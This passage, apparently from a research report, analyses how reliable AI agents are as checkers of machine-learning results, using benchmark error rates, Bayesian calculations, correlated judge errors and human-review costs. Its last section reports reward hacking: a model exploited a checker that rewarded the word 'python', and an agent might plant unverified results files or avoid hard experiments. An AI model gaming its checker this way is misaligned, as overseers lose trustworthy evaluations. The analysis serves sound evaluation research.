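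Asking the authors is another safeguard. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 133 results in 36 papers. In the first round, 85 checks failed, but 68 of those failures were judged not to warrant a request to the authors. Three of the 48 successful checks did warrant one. After human review, the audit raised 20 issues with ten papers' authors, who sent corrected code, missing material or explanations. Reviewers closed all 20 issues, but some results were still not fully reproduced, so a closed issue does not necessarily mean a confirmed result. Authors can also talk a checker out of a justified objection. In follow-up experiments on the ten papers, authors' statements influenced judgements about whether the authors needed to act.

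## What the cases share, and what their error rates imply for checking

The main tests of checkers and judges differ in who or what supplied the correct verdict, which determined the errors each test could measure.

| Test | Source of the correct verdict | Wrong results in the set? | Error it could measure | Figure obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench's judge | People graded each rubric item | None identified | The judge's errors about a run | F1 of 0.83 |
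| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Researchers ran the authors' code | No | Failures that can lead to false refutations | GPT-5.4 failed 5% or 49% of tasks, depending on the scaffold |
| Kohler and colleagues | Institute for Replication | No | False refutations | Best agent below a B on over a third of papers |
| Hans and Bilionis | The published results | None identified | False refutations | All 158 targets matched |
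| REPRO-Bench | Human reproduction reports | Yes, 20 of 112 papers | Both, reported together | 36.6% of scores right |
| ReplicatorBench | Human teams with new data | 19 of 39 claims did not replicate | Both, reported together | 76.9% of GPT-5's verdicts right |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | A judge audited each run | Unknown | Run-level errors | Agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the judge accepted 73 |
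| Chen and colleagues | Experts reviewed detected fabrications | Yes | False alarms among the detections | 2 of 144 detections wrong |
| ICML 2026 challenge | Organisers reviewed claimed falsifications | Yes, number unknown | Mistaken falsifications | 242 papers with conflicting verdicts |

None of these tests measured how often a checker confirms a machine-learning paper that is wrong. REPRO-Bench and ReplicatorBench come closest, but they concern social science, and their published accuracies combine false confirmations with false refutations. In the last two rows, people reviewed the negative verdicts. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the challenge's organisers re-verified every claimed falsification. Such review protects authors from false accusations, but reviewers never see the wrong results that the checker confirmed.

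The figures can't be ranked against each other, because an F1 on rubric items and a share of correct verdicts measure different things.

### How far to trust one verdict

Three numbers determine how far a reader can trust a verdict. Let $w$ be the base rate of wrong results, $c$ the share of right results that the checker confirms, and $f$ the share of wrong results that it confirms. If every attempt ends in a confirmation or a refutation, Bayes' rule gives

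$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confirmed}) = \frac{wf}{wf + (1-w)c}$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{refuted}) = \frac{(1-w)(1-c)}{(1-w)(1-c) + w(1-f)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a checker goes through 1,000 results, 20% of which are wrong, and confirms 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right results | Wrong results | Total | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
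| Refuted | 320 | 180 | 500 | 64% |

This checker's confirmations are fairly trustworthy, but more than half of its refutations are wrong. The next table keeps $c$ at 60% and varies the other two numbers.

| Base rate of wrong results | Share of wrong results confirmed | Mistaken confirmations | Mistaken refutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.9% | 89% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.6% | 92% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 95% |
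| 20% | 10% | 4% | 64% |
| 20% | 30% | 11% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

When $f$ is 60%, the checker confirms right and wrong results at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. If 5% of results are wrong, 95% of its confirmations are still correct, which could easily make it look reliable.

The base rate of wrong papers in machine learning is uncertain. Raff couldn't reproduce 93 of 255 papers. If all 93 were wrong, the base rate would be 36%, and the checker in the example would be mistaken in about 9% of its confirmations and 44% of its refutations. But many of those papers were probably right, so the true rate may be much lower.

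The base rate of wrong results in agent-written papers depends heavily on the source. Chen and colleagues labelled 0.4% of claims from one source and 53.6% of claims from another as fabricated. If those were the true rates of wrong results, the same checker's refutations would be mistaken 99% of the time for the first source and 28% of the time for the second.

Raising $c$ mainly reduces mistaken refutations, whereas lowering $f$ mainly reduces mistaken confirmations. If the checker in the example confirmed 90% of right results instead of 60%, mistaken refutations would fall from 64% to 31%, but mistaken confirmations only from 4% to 2.7%. If it kept the original $c$ but confirmed 2% of wrong results instead of 10%, mistaken confirmations would fall to 0.8%, but mistaken refutations only to 62%. A higher CORE-Bench score, which is mainly evidence about $c$, is therefore a better reason to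 trust refutations than to trust confirmations.

When $c$ is low, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against the paper. The strongest agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced 27 of 100 papers. If 20 of the 100 were wrong and the agent reproduced none of those, 53 of the 73 papers it didn't reproduce would still be right. A failed reproduction would then lower the probability that a paper is right only from 80% to 73%.

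### Correcting an overall rate

An evaluator who knows $c$ and $f$ can estimate how many results in a set hold, even though individual verdicts remain uncertain. The share $p$ that the checker confirms is a mixture of correct and false confirmations. If $\theta$ is the share of results that hold,

$$p = c\,\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{\theta} = \frac{p - f}{c - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, the checker confirmed half the results, so the estimate is $(0.5-0.1)/(0.6-0.1) = 0.8$, which is the true share.

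Without the correction, a reader might conclude that only half of the results hold. Whether the raw rate is too high or too low depends on the checker and on the share of results that hold. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are right and too low when more are. For the checker in the earlier example, that threshold is 20%, so its raw rate is too low for almost any plausible set of papers.

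The formula needs $f$, which evaluators can't measure using only papers that reproduce. Suppose an evaluator has measured $c = 60\%$ on papers known to reproduce, and the checker then confirms half of a new set of papers.

| Assumed share of wrong results confirmed | Estimated share of results that hold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% |

The same 500 confirmations are consistent with every row. Abid reports that 51% of papers in the ICML challenge had a verified claim, but nobody can correct that figure, or turn FabScore's count of fabrications into a total, for this reason.

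A handful of known wrong results is not enough either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge of product recommendations. On one catalogue, only three human labels were negative, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. For the checker in the example, three wrong papers can only give an estimated $f$ of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If it confirmed two of the three, the formula would estimate that 250% of results hold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that such estimates become unstable when the denominator, here $c-f$, is small.

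Larger samples narrow the confidence interval, but slowly. Suppose evaluators test the checker on 100 right and 100 wrong papers and measure rates of exactly 60% and 10%. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 98% for the share that holds. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from $c$, so in this case adding right papers would help more than adding wrong ones.

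*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On labelled pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used both rates to correct the classifier's results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that its error rates are the same in the large set as in the labelled one.

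That assumption is risky for papers written by agents. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers that supply training rewards. In one study, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model producing them was stronger, so $f$ rose from 32% to 83%. A checker tested on last year's agent-written papers might therefore confirm a much larger share of this year's wrong results.

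Error rates taken from a different checker are no more reliable. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) used one method to estimate error rates across three model families. The method underestimated the false acceptance rate by 16 to 31 percentage points for the Qwen models and the false rejection rate by about 53 points for Llama-3-8B.

### Checking the same result several times

Agents are cheap enough to run more than once, so an evaluator might make three attempts to reproduce a result and accept it if at least one confirms it. If the attempts are independent, this rule accepts a correct result with probability $1-0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ and a wrong one with probability $1-0.9^3 \approx 27\%$. The table compares this rule with stricter ones for the same 1,000 results.

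| Rule | Right results confirmed | Wrong results confirmed | Mistaken confirmations | Mistaken refutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 10% | 4% | 64% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% | 7% | 26% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 59% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 76% |

Accepting any one confirmation reduces the false refutations from 320 to 51 but increases the false confirmations from 20 to 54. Requiring all three confirmations almost eliminates false confirmations but rejects nearly four fifths of the correct results. The majority rule reduces both kinds of error slightly, but no rule reduces both as much as a better checker would.

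An agent that retries until it gets a match effectively accepts one confirmation out of many attempts. With ten independent attempts, the checker in the example would confirm 65% of wrong results.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

These calculations overstate the benefit of repetition if the attempts share errors. In the extreme case, three attempts always fail together and are no more reliable than one.

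*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

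Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this means for a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied each correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative,

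$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. Nine judges are worth 2.18 votes and three are worth about 1.7. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

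In a simple model of the effect on reproduction, the three attempts all give the same verdict with probability 0.391 and are independent otherwise. Each attempt has the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Right results confirmed, independent | Right results confirmed, correlated | Wrong results confirmed, independent | Wrong results confirmed, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 94% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
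| At least two of three | 65% | 63% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| All three | 22% | 37% | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Three confirmations in a row would be mistaken in about 0.1% of cases if errors were independent, but with correlated errors the rate is 2.6%, not much better than the 4% for a single attempt. The estimate of correlation comes from short language puzzles, some of which people also disagree about, so it is only a rough guide to checkers that run code.

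Peng and colleagues' results contradict this less than they seem to. Three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. But if two judges each err independently on 10% of items, both are wrong on 1% of items and at least one is wrong on 19%, so they share only about 5% of their errors. If the study measures overlap this way, 20% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.26 at the same error rate. A second judge would then still help considerably, but less than one whose errors were independent of the first's.

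Checking with a different model helps more than starting a new session with the same one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two review sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. Part of the difference may come from how many findings each model reported.

Checking work with the same model that produced it is especially risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as verifiers of answers to questions about medical images. With each answer's source hidden, all six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This difference remained after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

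Even checkers built on different models can be misled by the same bug in the original code or the same gap in the paper. Varying the checkers' methods would probably help more than varying their models. For example, one checker could run the original code, another could rewrite the evaluation, and a third could look for errors in the data.

### Flagging results for people to review

The harm from each error depends on what happens after the verdict. If people review every refutation, a false one wastes their time but does little lasting harm. A false confirmation is harder to correct because nobody looks at the result again. Still, it leaves the reader no worse off than if there were no checker, unless it makes people less careful.

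In the example, the checker sends 500 results to reviewers, and 320 of them are right. Suppose reviewers always reach the correct verdict and each review takes three hours, the limit Nadgir and colleagues set for recovering one published number by hand.

| | Reviews | Hours | Wrong results found | Hours per wrong result found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, review everything | 1,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 15 |
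| One check, 20% of results wrong | 500 | 1,500 | 180 | 8 |
| One check, 5% of results wrong | 425 | 1,275 | 45 | 28 |
| Any one of three independent checks, 20% wrong | 197 | 591 | 146 | 4 |

With one check and a base rate of 20%, false refutations take up 960 of the 1,500 hours, or 24 forty-hour weeks. The checker is still worth using because it halves the total work and finds 90% of the wrong results. Reviewing 500 results chosen at random would find only about half of the wrong ones.

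People's time would probably cost more than the agents. Salunkhe and colleagues report a cost of $12.21 per run, so 1,000 runs would cost about $12,000, while the 960 hours spent on right results would cost $48,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Rerunning refuted results before sending them to a person therefore makes sense, even though it lets more wrong results through. If the attempts are correlated as in the simple model above, the reruns leave about 315 results to review instead of 197, and the checker still misses about 41 wrong ones.

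Reporting inconclusive attempts separately also saves time. Suppose a failed installation stops the checker on a fifth of all papers, at the same rate whether their results are right or wrong, and that all of these previously counted as refutations. Reporting them as inconclusive reduces the number of refutations from 500 to 300, of which 53% are mistaken. Forty wrong results would be among the inconclusive cases, so someone would still have to decide whether to pursue the inconclusive cases.

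Reviewers could also check a random sample of confirmations, which would fill the largest gap in the evidence. If all 100 confirmations in a sample were right, the 95% upper limit on the share of mistaken confirmations would be about 3%. Checking 100 confirmations at three hours each would take 300 hours.

### Accepting results automatically

If a system accepts confirmed results without human review, false confirmations are the more harmful error. In the example, 4% of accepted results are wrong, so an agent that builds on ten of them, chosen at random, has a 34% chance of relying on at least one wrong result ($1-0.96^{10}$). If half of the original results were wrong, 14% of accepted results would be wrong and the chance would rise to 79%.

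A false refutation is less serious here if the system only sets the result aside and someone can check it later. But the losses may not be random, because checkers do worse on papers without code and on those that need more computing power. Automatic acceptance would therefore favour small experiments with complete code, and a reader who saw only the accepted results could get a distorted picture of which methods work.

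Requiring two or three confirmations is a sensible precaution when the attempts use different methods. Agreement between models is weaker evidence on its own. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all answered six of 46 difficult science questions wrong.

### Rewarding an agent during training

A checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns a high reward. If the checker's errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong work is proportional to $c-f$, the same difference that appears in the Rogan-Gladen formula. For the checker in the example, $c-f$ is 0.5, so the training signal is half as strong as with a perfect checker.

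The studies that Gupta and Joshi review, mostly of mathematics and programming, suggest that models often tolerate random errors in their training rewards well. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

False confirmations are worse when the agent can learn to cause them. In a controlled experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward.

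The false-confirmation rate before training can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. Suppose a checker confirms 10% of wrong papers because those papers happen to include a results file that the checker accepts without verifying. An agent in training could learn to include such a file in every paper, and the checker would then confirm nearly all of the agent's wrong papers.

False refutations can also affect what the agent learns. In one programming experiment, random false refutations did less damage than random false confirmations at the same value of $c-f$. The final scores were 16.0 and 14.6 respectively, compared with 20.8 without errors. But a checker's false refutations are unlikely to be random. If the checker usually fails to reproduce experiments that take days to run, an agent could get more reward by avoiding those experiments, even when they are the best way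 to answer the question.
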